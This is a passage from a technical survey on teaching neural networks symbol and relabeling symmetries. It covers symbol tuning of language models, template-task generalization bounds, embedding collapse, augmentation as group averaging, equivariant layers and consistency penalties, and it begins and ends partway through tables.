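| o3-mini | 64.04% | 0.53% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 30.08% | 2.66% |
| GPT-4o | 22.28% | 0.99% |

Test-time training means training a model further on the solved examples from the test puzzles before it answers. With this training, the larger model caught up with the small transformer, which averaged 86.73 percent over four different splits of the data.

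The three general-purpose models date from 2024 and early 2025, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones. They also weren't trained on these puzzles, while the small transformer was trained on tens of thousands. Comparing versions of the small transformer is more informative. Its average fell to 75.27 percent without the solved examples of single signals, and to 21.01 percent without the pairs. The network can add a third transformation to a pair much more reliably than it can build the whole combination from single transformations.

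### Symbol tuning of large language models

These small networks learned almost everything from relabeled data, but a large language model already has strong associations with words like "positive" before relabeling begins. *Unifying Attention Heads and Task Vectors via Hidden State Geometry* (2025) studies prompts that replace such labels with @ and #. Inside the model, the original labels emerge first, and the symbols emerge only in later layers. The two then compete up to the final layers, which probably lowers accuracy.

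Wei, Hou and colleagues (2023), in *Symbol Tuning Improves In-Context Learning in Language Models*, tried to train this habit out of four of Google's 2022 Flan-PaLM models. They took 22 collections of language tasks, such as judging sentiment or detecting paraphrases, and removed the instructions. In each prompt, they replaced the labels with random ones from a pool of about 30,000 numbers, letter combinations and words. Each prompt contained 2 to 10 demonstrations per label. They then tested the models on 11 new tasks, with labels from a separate pool of about 270,000.

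On test prompts with arbitrary labels, accuracy rose by 5.5 to 11.1 points without instructions and by 9.3 to 15.8 points with them. When the labels were meaningful, the three larger models improved slightly. The smallest lost 7.3 points without instructions and 6.3 with them, apparently because it had learned to treat all labels as arbitrary.

Wei and colleagues also used two tests that differ more from the training data. In the list-function test, the model gets four pairs of number lists and must infer the rule, such as "remove the last element". In the flipped-label test, the labels "positive" and "negative" are swapped in both the demonstrations and the correct answer, so a positive review counts as negative. To check that the improvement did not come just from more training, they trained other copies of the models for just as long on ordinary instructions.

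| Model | List functions: before | With more instruction training | With symbol tuning | Flipped labels: before | With more instruction training | With symbol tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 19.2% | 23.1% | 37.4% | 26.5% | 26.3% | 53.0% |
| 62 billion | 56.1% | 56.3% | 67.2% | 23.8% | 24.2% | 57.5% |
| 62 billion, longer pretraining | 54.7% | 65.0% | 70.2% | 27.3% | 26.5% | 62.3% |
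| 540 billion | 69.5% | 68.9% | 73.1% | 20.7% | 19.2% | 54.7% |

On list functions, the gains are 18.2 points for the 8-billion-parameter model, 11.1 for the first 62-billion model and 3.6 for the largest. The gains shrink across these three models partly because the larger ones had less room to improve, but symbol tuning also removed only 12 percent of the largest model's errors, compared with 23 percent for the smallest and 25 percent for the first 62-billion model. The largest model also had the least symbol tuning, because its performance dropped after 1,000 steps. The 62-billion model with longer pretraining gained 15.5 points, but 10.3 of them came from ordinary instruction training.

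Before symbol tuning, the models scored between 20 and 30 percent on tasks with flipped labels, where guessing gives 50 percent, so they usually stuck to the ordinary meaning of the labels. Symbol tuning largely stopped this, but average accuracy rose only slightly above chance. The models did much better than chance on a few tasks, so some of them could follow the reversed labels in at least some cases.

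There doesn't seem to be a direct replication on newer models. *Spoken Language Understanding on Unseen Tasks With In-Context Learning* (2025) adapts the method to models that process speech, with class names such as "alpha" and "beta". *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025) reuses the 11 test tasks and includes a separate experiment with reversed yes and no answers. In that experiment, prompting alone did badly, and further training on sequences of examples helped considerably. But that training adapts a model to a particular task, so the result does not show whether models can learn to accept arbitrary labels in general.

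### A new language for every sequence

Relabeling a collection of texts leaves their grammar and subject matter unchanged, and a model can still memorize both. *Learning to Learn a Language* (Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich, 2026) avoids this by generating a new artificial language for every training sequence. Each language is a random network of 8 to 32 nodes, and each node holds a number between −1 and 1. At every step, a node computes its next value from a few nodes, using a randomly chosen formula plus a little noise. Some nodes change only every second or fourth step, or less often, which creates connections between distant parts of the sequence. The signs of the first eight nodes give the eight bits of one output byte.

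Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich trained a model with 300 million parameters on 150 billion such bytes and no real text. They then tested it on Wikipedia text in six languages without updating its weights. A model that gives every byte value equal probability needs eight bits to encode each byte, and better predictions reduce that number. After a million bytes of context, this model needed between 0.9 and 2.4 bits per byte, depending on the language. It also compressed computer code, music, speech and three other kinds of data better than the general-purpose programs gzip and PPMd.

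In the formula for the best prediction, g now stands for an entire language instead of one of the k! ways to permute k labels. The model has to infer both the structure and the names from the context. Varying the structure can also distinguish rules that relabeling alone cannot.

Even so, the model did not always find exact rules. After 8,192 examples, it could name the larger of two three-digit numbers 97 percent of the time if one was half the other, but only 68 percent of the time if the smaller was 14/15 of the larger. An exact rule, such as comparing the digits from left to right, would work equally well in both cases. The model also predicts text less well than ordinary language models do. Real language partly influenced its training, because the researchers chose the generator's settings by how well the resulting models predicted real text. The researchers did not compare the model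 with one trained on relabeled text, so it remains unclear how much the new structures contribute beyond new names.

### Choosing what to relabel and what to show

A researcher who uses the procedure must decide whether to relabel inputs, outputs or both. If the same symbols occur on both sides, as in Sudoku, both must change in the same way. In SCAN the verbs and the actions are separate vocabularies and can have separate mappings. Let m be the original assignment of actions to verbs, g the relabeling of the verbs and h the relabeling of the actions. The new assignment is

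h m g⁻¹

If h is a uniformly random permutation, every assignment is equally likely whatever g is, so relabeling the actions alone makes the meanings unpredictable. But if only the actions were relabeled, "jump" would still occur only by itself in the training data. Relabeling the verbs can turn "walk twice" into "jump twice", which trains the network on "jump" in combinations and is a good reason to relabel both sides, as Lake and Baroni did. In symbol tuning, the inputs must stay unchanged because a review with random words would no longer express an opinion. Other researchers have redrawn the symbols of algebra problems, all the tokens of a text or the embeddings of images.

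Instructions can make the demonstrations partly redundant. Given the instruction "Is this sentence subjective or objective?", a model needs the demonstrations only to learn which answer is called "foo". Without the instruction, it must also infer the task from them. Wei and colleagues removed instructions and meaningful labels together, so their results cannot separate the two effects. When they mixed symbol-tuning data with ordinary instruction-training data, making it about 16 percent of the mixture was enough for most of the benefit on ordinary prompts. The ability to follow flipped labels improved steadily as that share increased.

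The number of demonstrations matters less than what they contain. COGS has hundreds of nouns, and a few random sentences would rarely include the nouns in the query. Lake and Baroni therefore added a solved sentence containing each word whose meaning had changed. The labels must also be consistent within a prompt. When Wei and colleagues drew a new random label for each demonstration, the models had nothing to infer from the examples, and they did no better with arbitrary labels than models without symbol tuning.

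The kind of symbol can matter more than how many symbols there are. The 62-billion-parameter model reached 54.2 percent on flipped labels after training with words as labels, but only 30.7 percent with numbers and 33.5 percent with letter combinations. Words probably work better because the model already associates them with meanings that it must learn to ignore. Reducing the pool from about 30,000 labels to 30 lowered accuracy on the 11 new tasks only slightly, with the largest loss in the smallest model.

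## How much variety the relabeling needs

Anyone relabeling training data must choose how many different symbols to use and how many relabeled copies of each example to make. More symbols help a network handle symbols it hasn't seen, while more copies help it treat the training symbols as interchangeable. One can't replace the other, because a lookup table can be invariant under every permutation of the training symbols and still have no entry for a new symbol.

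### Template tasks and data diversity

Boix-Adserà and colleagues study the number of symbols in a family of problems they call template tasks. A template is a string that can contain placeholders, called wildcards and written as Greek letters. A substitution map replaces each wildcard with a different symbol that does not already occur in the template. For example, the template ααβST matches QQRST. It does not match QQQST, because α and β would both be Q, or QQSST, because β would be S, which is already in the template.

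The same/different task has two templates, αα with the label +1 and αβ with the label −1. Another task uses two programs as templates, "α = 1; β = −1; print(α)" with the label +1, and the same program ending in "print(β)" with the label −1. Each training example combines a random template with a random substitution map. A network generalizes to unseen symbols if its output is close to the right label for every string that matches a template, even if none of the string's symbols occurred in training.

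For any finite set of templates that never match the same string, Boix-Adserà and colleagues prove that a sufficiently wide one-layer transformer satisfies

|f̂(x) − f*(z)| ≤ C √(log(1/δ)/n) + C √(1/ρ)

with probability at least 1 − δ − exp(−cn). Here f̂(x) is the network's output for a string x, f*(z) is the right label for its template z, n is the number of training examples, and δ is a failure probability that one can choose. The constants C and c depend on the task and the network's settings. The quantity ρ measures the diversity of the data:

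ρ = the minimum, over all templates z and symbols t, of 1 / P(t replaces a wildcard in z)

In the same/different task with m equally likely symbols, a given symbol appears in a string from αα with probability 1/m and in a string from αβ with probability 2/m. ρ is the reciprocal of the larger probability, or m/2. The diversity term C√(1/ρ) is therefore C√(2/m), so quadrupling m halves it.

| Symbols m | ρ | √(1/ρ) | Chance that two "different" strings share a symbol |
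|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4 | 0.50 | 46.4% |
| 32 | 16 | 0.25 | 12.3% |
| 128 | 64 | 0.125 | 3.1% |
| 512 | 256 | 0.0625 | 0.8% |

Since ρ depends on the most common symbol, a large alphabet does not guarantee a large ρ. If the variable name "x" occurs in half of the programs from one template, ρ is at most 2, even if the other half use a million different names. Drawing the names uniformly avoids this. More examples do not make up for a small ρ, because the diversity term does not contain n.

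The theorem applies to infinitely wide networks in which only the last layer is trained and all other weights keep their random starting values. In an experiment, training only the last layer was enough to generalize to new symbols, but it took more examples and more passes over the data than training the whole network. The bound is therefore a better guide to the trend than to the number of symbols a real network needs. Tong and Pehlevan estimate that networks whose representations change a great deal need about five symbols, which also suggests that the bound can greatly overestimate the number needed.

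Boix-Adserà and colleagues drew the symbols for n training examples from an alphabet of n symbols. The number of examples and the size of the alphabet therefore grew together, so the experiments do not test the two terms separately. Performance on new symbols improved as n grew, but even the two-program task needed a surprisingly large n. Longer templates and more wildcards generally made the tasks harder, while fixed symbols in the templates made them easier.

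### Why fully connected networks fail

In a fully connected network of the kind that Marcus criticized, every position in the string has its own input unit for each symbol. Boix-Adserà and colleagues prove that such a network fails on templates made only of wildcards, however many examples it trains on. For the same/different task, with C and D absent from training, the argument has five steps:

1. The input units for C and D are inactive in every training example.
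2. The starting weights are random draws from one distribution. Exchanging the weights of the units for "C in second position" and "D in second position" therefore gives an equally likely starting network.
3. Because both units are inactive, the exchange does not affect how training changes the rest of the network. The original and the exchanged network remain equally likely after any number of steps.
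4. The exchange turns the network's response to CC into its response to CD. Averaged over the random starting weights, the two strings must therefore get the same output, a.
5. The right outputs are +1 and −1. Whatever a is, the expected squared error is at least 1 for one of the strings, and a network that always outputs 0 does just as well.

The proof applies to standard gradient descent and Adam, a widely used variant. Some weights solve the task, but training does not reliably find them.

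A transformer escapes this argument because it represents a symbol by the same list of numbers, called an embedding, in every position. Exchanging C and D then turns CC into DD and CD into DC, but it can't turn CC into CD. Attention, the part of a transformer that relates positions to one another, can also compare the symbols directly. Let X be a matrix with one row per position, containing a 1 in the column for that position's symbol and 0 elsewhere. The entry of XXᵀ in row i and column j is 1 if positions i and j hold the same symbol and 0 if they don't:

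```
AA, BB, CC:   1 1        AB, BC, CD:   1 0
              1 1                      0 1
```

The matrix is the same for every relabeling of a string, but it differs between the two templates.

The proof for transformers relies on this difference. When only the last layer learns, the network predicts by combining the training labels according to how similar the new string is to each training string. If two strings share no symbols, their similarity depends only on their templates. CC therefore has nearly the same similarities to the training data as AA and BB, and the network gives it roughly their average label. In the corresponding approximation for fully connected networks, similarity depends only on the number of positions where two strings have the same symbol. That number is zero for CC and AA, and also for CC and AB, so the network can't use it to determine the label for CC.

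Training strings that share symbols disturb this pattern, and a larger alphabet makes such collisions rarer. Guan and Bradic (2026), in *When Symbol Names Should Not Matter*, show that ρ alone does not determine how much the collisions disturb it. For example, 20 symbols can form 190 pairs. If every symbol always appears with the same partner in "different" strings, only 10 pairs remain, but each symbol is as common as before and ρ is still 10. Two of these strings then share either both symbols or neither. Drawing a new combination for every example is therefore worthwhile, in addition to making each symbol equally common.

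Guan and Bradic also replace the squared error with the logistic loss, a standard error measure for classification. A classifier only has to get the sign of its output right, so it can tolerate some disturbance from collisions. If the ideal classifier, without collisions, is right by a margin larger than this disturbance, the trained one is right on new symbols too. Like Boix-Adserà and colleagues, they train only the last layer.

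### Making comparison and copying easier

Although attention can compare symbols, a standard transformer may need a lot of data to learn to do so. An attention head scores each pair of positions using the matrix

X W_K W_Qᵀ Xᵀ

where W_K and W_Q contain trainable weights. Boix-Adserà and colleagues replace W_K W_Qᵀ with W_K W_Qᵀ + aI, where I is the identity matrix and a is a single trainable number. This adds aXXᵀ to the scores, so the head can directly raise or lower the score of equal symbols. On several template tasks, the change reduced the amount of data needed by about a factor of ten. Some heads in GPT-2, a language model from 2019, have a similar pattern after ordinary training on text, which might explain why the pretrained model learned a template task better than a randomly initialized copy.

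More variety may not be enough for tasks that require the network to output a new symbol. In the simplest example, the template α has the label α, so the network only has to copy its input. It trains on A, B and C and must then copy D. Boix-Adserà and colleagues prove that, in the limit of very long embeddings, a one-layer attention network makes no progress on D, at least early in training. Training changes the weights in directions given by the embeddings of A, B and C. The embeddings are long random lists of numbers, which are nearly perpendicular to each other, so these changes barely affect D. Larger networks therefore do worse on this task.

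The repair again adds one number per head. The matrix W_V W_Oᵀ determines what a head passes on from the positions it attends to, and replacing it with W_V W_Oᵀ + bI lets the head pass on an embedding unchanged. Once training has increased b on familiar symbols, copying works for new ones too. Adding both numbers to all 144 heads of GPT-2 added 288 parameters to its 117 million. When the model was trained from scratch on Wikipedia text, this change lowered its perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts text) from 64.00 to 60.46 on a small collection and from 16.83 to 16.40 on a larger one.

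| Problem | Original matrix | Replacement | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognizing equal symbols takes too much data | W_K W_Qᵀ | W_K W_Qᵀ + aI | Equal symbols get a separate score |
| The network cannot output a new symbol | W_V W_Oᵀ | W_V W_Oᵀ + bI | The head can pass a symbol on unchanged |

The copying repair is not enough when a problem contains several new symbols. In *To See the Unseen*, Lazić, Fowl and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on logic problems such as "If A then B. A is true. Is B true?", with up to 20 variables and 40 rules. The models had to write out their reasoning, which required copying variable names. To choose a symbol, a transformer compares its internal state with an output vector for each symbol. The researchers found that the output vectors of unseen symbols become almost identical during training, so a network cannot pick the right one from several new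 symbols. Many transformers also use these vectors as input embeddings, which makes the new symbols hard to distinguish in the question as well.

They explain the collapse with a bound for gradient descent with weight decay, a common technique that shrinks all weights slightly at each step. One step multiplies the distance between the output vectors of two unseen symbols by at most

1 − η(λ − r²p)

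where η is the step size, λ is the strength of the weight decay, r is the maximum length of the network's internal state, and p is the highest probability that the network gives to either symbol on any training example. As the network learns that these symbols never occur, p approaches zero. With η = 0.001 and λ = 0.1, less than 1 percent of the original distance would remain after 50,000 steps.

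Lazić and colleagues got reliable results on new symbols by combining a copying mechanism, a large variety of training symbols, and a way to prevent the collapse. For the last of these, they either froze the embeddings at their random starting values or periodically reset them during training. The collapse also occurs in Google's Gemma 3 models, which have 99 tokens reserved for later use. The embeddings of these tokens are so similar that they make a poor starting point for further training.

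### Augmentation as averaging over a group

The number of copies matters for a different reason. Chen, Dobriban and Lee (2020), in *A Group-Theoretic Framework for Data Augmentation*, treat augmentation as averaging over all the transformations in a group. For any function f, the orbit average is

f̄(x) = the average of f(gx) over all g in the group

If transformed examples are exactly as common as the originals, f̄ has the same mean as f, and its variance is never larger:

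variance of f = variance of f̄ + average variance of f within an orbit

Suppose a network gives the following scores for "same", and the four strings are equally common:

| String | Score f | Orbit average f̄ |
|---|---|---|
| AA | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| BB | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| AB | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| BA | 0.2 | 0.3 |

The scores have a variance of 0.065. The difference between the two orbits, which the task depends on, contributes 0.040, and differences within the orbits, which reflect only names, contribute 0.025. Averaging removes the 0.025.

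The same reasoning applies to any quantity estimated from data. If the symmetry is exact, averaging an estimate over all transformed versions of the data set leaves its systematic error, or bias, unchanged and cannot increase its variance, so its mean squared error cannot rise. If the symmetry is only approximate, averaging introduces some bias and helps only if the reduction in variance outweighs it.

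This benefit doesn't require storing the whole group. The usual procedure applies a new random transformation to an example each time the example is used. Chen and colleagues point out that the resulting weight changes match, on average, those computed from the error averaged over the entire group. Averaging the error is not quite the same as averaging the network's predictions, so the trained network need not be exactly invariant.

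### How many copies are enough

Fresh transformations are not always practical, for example if each one requires a slow simulation. Tahmasebi, Weber and Jegelka (2026), in *Data Augmentation*, analyze what happens with a fixed random subset S of the group, applied to every training example. They study projection estimators, which express the unknown function as a combination of r fixed building blocks and estimate each coefficient by averaging over the data. They assume that transforming any function in this r-dimensional space gives another function in the space, that the transformations preserve the reference distribution of the inputs, and that S is a uniform random sample. If r_inv is the dimension of the invariant part of the space, the expected squared error beyond the best invariant approximation is, up to constants,

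r_inv/n + r/(n|S|)

Full augmentation removes the r/(n|S|) term. But once |S| reaches about r/r_inv, that term is no larger than the other one, so further copies can reduce the error by at most a constant factor. The size of the group does not appear in the formula.

Consider functions on two-digit strings made from nine digits. There are 81 strings, so an unrestricted function has r = 81 free values. An invariant function has only r_inv = 2, one for equal digits and one for different digits. The threshold is therefore 81/2, or about 41 copies, although the group has 362,880 members. If both unknown constants are 1, the error falls as follows:

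| Random relabelings in S | Expected error × n |
|---|---|
| No augmentation | 81.0 |
| 10 | 10.1 |
| 41 | 4.0 |
| 200 | 2.4 |
| 1,000 | 2.1 |
| All 362,880 | 2.0 |

The formula describes the average result over random choices of S for a single problem. If one fixed set has to work for every function in the space, the number of copies needed grows by a factor of about log r, to roughly 180 in this example.

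Exact invariance can require far more relabelings. Tahmasebi and colleagues prove that it requires the whole group if the function space is rich enough. For the two-digit strings, however, 72 carefully chosen permutations are enough, because together they send each pair of different digits to every such pair exactly once.

These results don't directly apply to neural networks. For a projection estimator, adding transformed data has the same effect as averaging the fitted function over the same transformations, but this isn't true of most networks. In an experiment from *Exact equivariance, kept through training, buys zero-shot generalisation across the symmetry group* (2026), augmentation with the full group reduced a network's equivariance error from 1.40 to 0.078 in two dimensions and from 1.22 to 0.051 in three. A network with the symmetry built in had an error below 0.000001 in both cases.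 Even complete coverage of the group may therefore leave an ordinary network with an error that more transformed copies of the data will not remove.

### Which symmetries a transformer learns easily

The number of copies needed also depends on how well the symmetry suits the network. In *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?*, Santos-Escriche, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers with about 51,000 parameters to classify 3D shapes represented as sets of points. They varied the number of transformed copies per shape and measured accuracy and invariance error, which is how much the predicted probabilities change when the shape is transformed.

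They compared nine groups of transformations:

| Transformations | Adjustable numbers | How readily the transformer learned them |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling | 1 | Easiest |
| Translation; rotation; rotation with reflection | 3 each | Easiest |
| Rotation and translation together | 6 | Harder |
| Rotation, translation and scaling together | 7 | Harder |
| Linear maps that preserve volume | 8 | Hardest |
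| All invertible linear maps | 9 | Hardest |
| Invertible linear maps with translation | 12 | Hardest |

One data set, ModelNet10, contains ten categories of everyday objects. Stretching or shearing an object might change its category, so the researchers also created a data set whose labels stay correct under all nine kinds of transformation. Its five classes are a sphere, a ring, a double ring, two separate spheres and two linked rings. The transformer still had trouble with the last three groups in the table on this data set, even with many copies, so wrong labels cannot explain the difficulty.

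Santos-Escriche and colleagues emphasize that the easier transformations preserve angles. But the hardest groups also have the most adjustable numbers, so the same number of random copies covers them more sparsely, and the experiment does not fully separate the two explanations. Coverage cannot fully explain the difference, because rotation needed more copies than translation on ModelNet10, although both have three adjustable numbers.

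Combining symmetries adds no difficulty in principle, because a model that is exactly invariant to each one is also invariant to their combinations. But training on a limited number of copies makes the model only approximately invariant, and small errors can add up. The same parts of the network must also handle several transformations at once.

To test whether the network had learned more than the transformations in its training data, the researchers restricted the training range and then used larger transformations:

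| Transformation | Training range | Test of extrapolation |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation, with or without reflection | 0 to 90 degrees | 90 to 180 degrees |
| Translation | 0 to 1.5 units | 1.5 to 3 units |
| Scaling | 1 to 1.5 times | 1.5 to 2 times |

The transformer remained approximately invariant outside the training range. Translation was the hardest, although it had been among the easiest when training and testing used the same range. In a separate test on predicting molecular properties, more copies from the narrow range also improved results on the larger transformations. Extra copies can therefore help a network learn a general rule even if they do not extend the range.

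The researchers also looked for the mechanisms inside the trained networks. For rotation, the pattern of attention between points barely changed when the shape turned. Attention can achieve this by comparing points through their inner products, since a rotation R satisfies RRᵀ = I and therefore

(XR)(XR)ᵀ = X RRᵀ Xᵀ = XXᵀ

The matrix XXᵀ also makes the same/different task solvable for a transformer. Relabeling symbols multiplies X by a permutation matrix P, which satisfies PPᵀ = I too. It is therefore plausible that attention learns the relabeling symmetry readily, but the experiments involved only geometric transformations.

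For translation, attention often concentrated on a single landmark point, and the network seemed to subtract that point's position from the others. This subtraction uses the residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output. Simplified networks without these connections could not learn both to be invariant to translation and to classify the shapes. For scaling, a normalization step removes most of the effect of size, and the attention output is large enough to outweigh what remains in the residual connections. The researchers did not alter these mechanisms in the full networks to test whether they cause the invariance. Larger models and other kinds of data may behave differently.

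### Choosing the number of symbols and copies

No formula gives both numbers for an ordinary neural network, because the constants are unknown. A reasonable procedure is to increase one quantity at a time and keep everything else fixed:

1. Set aside some symbols for testing and draw the training symbols uniformly from the rest, with new combinations in every example.
2. If relabeling is cheap, draw a new relabeling each time an example is used. There is then no number of copies to choose.
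3. If the copies have to be stored, start with a small number, such as 8 or 16, and keep doubling it. Use the same original examples and the same number of training steps each time.
4. Quadruple the number of symbols without changing the number of examples, and measure the error on the held-out symbols.
5. Repeat each run with several random starting points. Stop increasing a quantity when the improvement is no larger than the variation between these runs.

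The error bound for template tasks offers a rough way to predict the benefit of more symbols. Suppose the average absolute error on held-out symbols has the form E(m) = a + b/√m, where a is the part that more symbols cannot remove. Quadrupling m halves b/√m, so two measurements are enough to estimate the floor:

a = 2E(4m) − E(m)

If the error is 0.20 with 32 symbols and 0.14 with 128, the estimated floor is 0.08, and 512 symbols should bring the error to about 0.11. If the two errors are instead 0.20 and 0.19, the estimated floor is 0.18, and more symbols are unlikely to help much. The formula comes from an upper bound, so checking the prediction requires a third measurement.

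When deciding whether to add more copies, the most useful measurement is the invariance error on new examples made from the training symbols, alongside the ordinary test error. If both are still falling, more copies are worth trying. If only the invariance error is falling, the network is becoming more consistent without getting more answers right, much as Tahmasebi and colleagues' formula predicts beyond r/r_inv. If the invariance error levels off at an unacceptable value, changing the network is more promising than adding copies.

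A network can also be nearly invariant on familiar symbols and still fail on held-out ones. If the task requires the network to output new symbols, the embeddings of those symbols may have collapsed to nearly the same vector, which one can check by measuring their pairwise similarity. If the network is nearly invariant on both sets of symbols but still gives wrong answers, it needs examples from other orbits rather than more relabeled copies.

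## Building the symmetry into the network instead of the data

A network trained on relabeled copies usually learns a symmetry only approximately. The alternative is to design the network so that no setting of its weights can break the symmetry, usually by forcing certain weights to be equal.

Suppose a layer receives one number for each of n interchangeable symbols and returns a new number for each. An ordinary linear layer multiplies the list of inputs x by an n × n matrix W. Equivariance requires WPx = PWx for every input x and every permutation matrix P, which is the same as

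PWPᵀ = W

The left side is W with its rows and columns reordered in the same way, so W must have equal entries at any two positions that a permutation can exchange. Some permutation moves any diagonal position to any other, so all diagonal entries are equal. The same holds for the positions off the diagonal. Writing b for the entries off the diagonal and a + b for those on it gives

W = aI + b11ᵀ

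where 1 is a column of n ones. For n = 9, the 81 weights reduce to 2. Each output is then y_i = a x_i + b(x_1 + … + x_n). With a = 2 and b = −1, the layer turns (4, 1, 1) into (2, −4, −4) and (1, 4, 1) into (−4, 2, −4).

The two weights correspond to the two orbits of two-letter strings, one with equal letters and one with different letters. For any group of permutations, the number of free weights is the number of orbits of pairs, which equals the average over the group of

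(number of symbols that g leaves in place)²

For all permutations of nine digits, this average is 2. Killer sudoku allows only two permutations. One leaves all nine digits in place and the other leaves only the 5 in place, so the average is (81 + 1)/2 = 41, and the layer has 41 free weights.

### Stacking the layers

One number per symbol is rarely enough, so practical networks give each symbol a row of c numbers. If X is the matrix of these rows, a layer computes

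Y = σ(XA + 11ᵀXB)

where A and B are weight matrices and σ is a nonlinear function applied to each number separately. Permuting the rows of X permutes the rows of Y. If two layers f and h are both equivariant, then h(f(PX)) = h(Pf(X)) = Ph(f(X)), so a stack of any depth is equivariant too. To get an invariant answer, the network adds up the rows at the end, since their order doesn't affect the sum.

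A very small network of this kind solves the same/different task. Give each symbol two numbers, which record whether it occurs in the first position and whether it occurs in the second. For each symbol, compute

max(0, first + second − 1)

and add up the results. In AA, the row for A is (1, 1), so the total is 1. In AB, the rows are (1, 0) and (0, 1), so the total is 0. The same weights give 1 for CC and 0 for CD. All symbols use the same weights, so training on A and B also trains the network for C, which avoids the problem that Marcus identified.

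Cohen and Welling introduced group-equivariant convolutional networks in 2016, which extend the weight sharing of ordinary convolutional networks to rotations and reflections. Zaheer and colleagues used the permutation layer in Deep Sets, a 2017 architecture for unordered collections. A later section compares a puzzle solver with built-in symbol symmetry to networks trained on relabeled puzzles.

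Exact symmetry also has a drawback. If a transformation leaves the input unchanged, so that gx = x, then f(x) = f(gx) = g f(x), and the transformation must leave the output unchanged too. Given an empty Sudoku grid, an equivariant network has to score all nine digits equally in every cell, so it cannot choose one of the many valid solutions without an outside source of randomness. *Pushing the limits of unconstrained machine-learned interatomic potentials* (Bigi, Pegolo and colleagues, 2026) describes a physical example, using models that predict the energy of a group of atoms and the forces on them. In one unstable arrangement of titanium atoms, symmetry makes an equivariant model's predicted forces exactly zero, so the simulated atoms never leave that arrangement. In a model without built-in rotation symmetry, small asymmetries push them toward a more stable one.

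### The exact gain from averaging over the group

The orbit average introduced earlier turns any existing predictor f into an invariant one. For an equivariant task, it also has to undo each transformation on the output side:

f̄(x) = the average of g⁻¹f(gx) over all g in the group

Elesedy and Zaidi (2021), in *Provably Strict Generalisation Benefit for Equivariant Models*, calculated exactly how much this reduces the error. They assume that the right answer is Y = f*(X) + ξ, where f* is equivariant and ξ is noise with mean zero that is independent of X. They also assume that the data distribution is itself invariant, meaning that transformed inputs are exactly as common as the originals. For squared error and transformations that preserve the lengths of outputs,

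E‖Y − f(X)‖² − E‖Y − f̄(X)‖² = E‖f(X) − f̄(X)‖²

The proof splits f into f̄ and a remainder f − f̄ that averages to zero over the group. The error of f̄, f* − f̄, is equivariant and the distribution is invariant, so the product of this error and the remainder averages to zero. The mean squared error of f is therefore the mean square of f* − f̄ plus the mean square of f − f̄, and averaging f over the group removes only the second term.

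The scores from the previous section can serve as an example, with 1 as the right output for "same" and 0 for "different":

| String | Score f | Squared error | Orbit average f̄ | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.7 | 0.09 |
| BB | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.7 | 0.09 |
| AB | 0.4 | 0.16 | 0.3 | 0.09 |
| BA | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.3 | 0.09 |
| Mean | | 0.115 | | 0.090 |

The gain is 0.025, the within-orbit variance calculated earlier, but it depends on the assumption about the data. If only AA and AB occurred, equally often, averaging would raise the error from 0.085 to 0.090, because the network happens to do better than average on those two strings.

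Elesedy and Zaidi also worked out the average gain for least-squares regression with d inputs, k outputs and n training examples. The inputs are independent and normally distributed, and σ² is the noise variance of each output. For n > d + 1, the gain is

σ² (dk − s)/(n − d − 1)

where s is the number of free weights in an equivariant map. With nine interchangeable inputs and outputs, dk = 81 and s = 2. At 100 training examples, the gain is 79σ²/90, or about 0.88σ², and only 0.02σ² of the error from noisy training data remains. At 1,000 examples, the gain is just 0.08σ². In this simple model, then, the symmetry is worth much less when data are plentiful, which is also the usual argument against building it into large networks.

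### Canonicalization, frame averaging and test-time averaging

Averaging over every permutation of nine digits is impractical, but several methods that take less computation work with an ordinary network. One is canonicalization, which maps every version of an input to one standard form before the network processes it. For example, one can rename symbols in order of first appearance, with the first becoming A and the second B. If the answer contains symbols, one reverses the renaming afterward. The method is exactly equivariant and takes a single pass through the network.

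In the same/different task, canonicalization turns CC into AA and CD into AB, so even the lookup table from the first section gets every string right. Canonicalization also works for the digits of a Sudoku puzzle. A puzzle with a unique solution contains at least eight of the nine digits, because if two were missing, swapping them in the solution would give a second solution. At most one digit is therefore missing, and it gets the one remaining name. Finding a standard form for the rows and columns as well is harder.

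But a small change to a string can change its standard form abruptly. QRQ becomes ABA, while SQRQ becomes ABCB, so adding one symbol at the front changes the names of all the others. The network then has to learn that B and C in the second string have the same relation as A and B in the first.

Frame averaging helps when an input has no unique standard form. It averages the network's output over a small set of transformations, called a frame, that depends on the input. For example, ranking the symbols in AABC by frequency instead of first appearance leaves B and C tied for second place, so the frame contains both orders and the network runs twice. The result is exactly equivariant if transforming the input transforms the frame in the matching way. The number of runs depends on the number of ties, and if all nine digits tie, the frame is the whole group again.

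Test-time averaging instead uses k random transformations and averages the resulting predictions. Elesedy and Zaidi point out that this estimates the full group average. Under their assumptions, the expected error with independent, uniformly random transformations is

error of f̄ + (gain from full averaging)/k

In the example above, five random relabelings give an expected error of 0.090 + 0.025/5 = 0.095. Ten relabelings achieve 90 percent of the possible gain, regardless of the group's size. According to Bigi and colleagues, simulations that run for many steps can do this averaging with negligible extra computation by rotating the atoms at random before each step, which avoids systematic long-term errors.

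### Penalties for inconsistent outputs

A consistency penalty adds a term to the training error that grows when the network treats two versions of an input differently, such as

λ × the average of ‖f(x) − f(gx)‖²

The weight λ determines how much consistency counts relative to accuracy. This method needs no special layers or extra work after training, but it does not guarantee consistency on new inputs. A network can also be perfectly consistent by giving every input the same output.

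Moskalev, Sepliarskaia and colleagues (2023), in *On genuine invariance learning without weight-tying*, compared a penalty against both shared weights and augmentation alone. They trained small fully connected networks on 10,000 handwritten digits, leaving out the 9s so that the networks couldn't confuse them with rotated 6s. They measured accuracy, how much the raw outputs changed under a transformation, and whether the network relied on the same parts of the digit before and after the transformation.

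| Transformation | Method | Accuracy | Change in raw outputs | Similarity of the parts used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quarter turns | Shared weights | 94.6% | 0 | 1.00 |
| Quarter turns | Augmentation | 94.0% | 98.6 | 0.17 |
| Quarter turns | Augmentation and penalty | 87.9% | 0.02 | 0.95 |
| Sideways shifts | Shared weights | 96.6% | 0 | 1.00 |
| Sideways shifts | Augmentation | 96.2% | 50.8 | 0.57 |
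| Sideways shifts | Augmentation and penalty | 93.1% | 0.01 | 0.95 |

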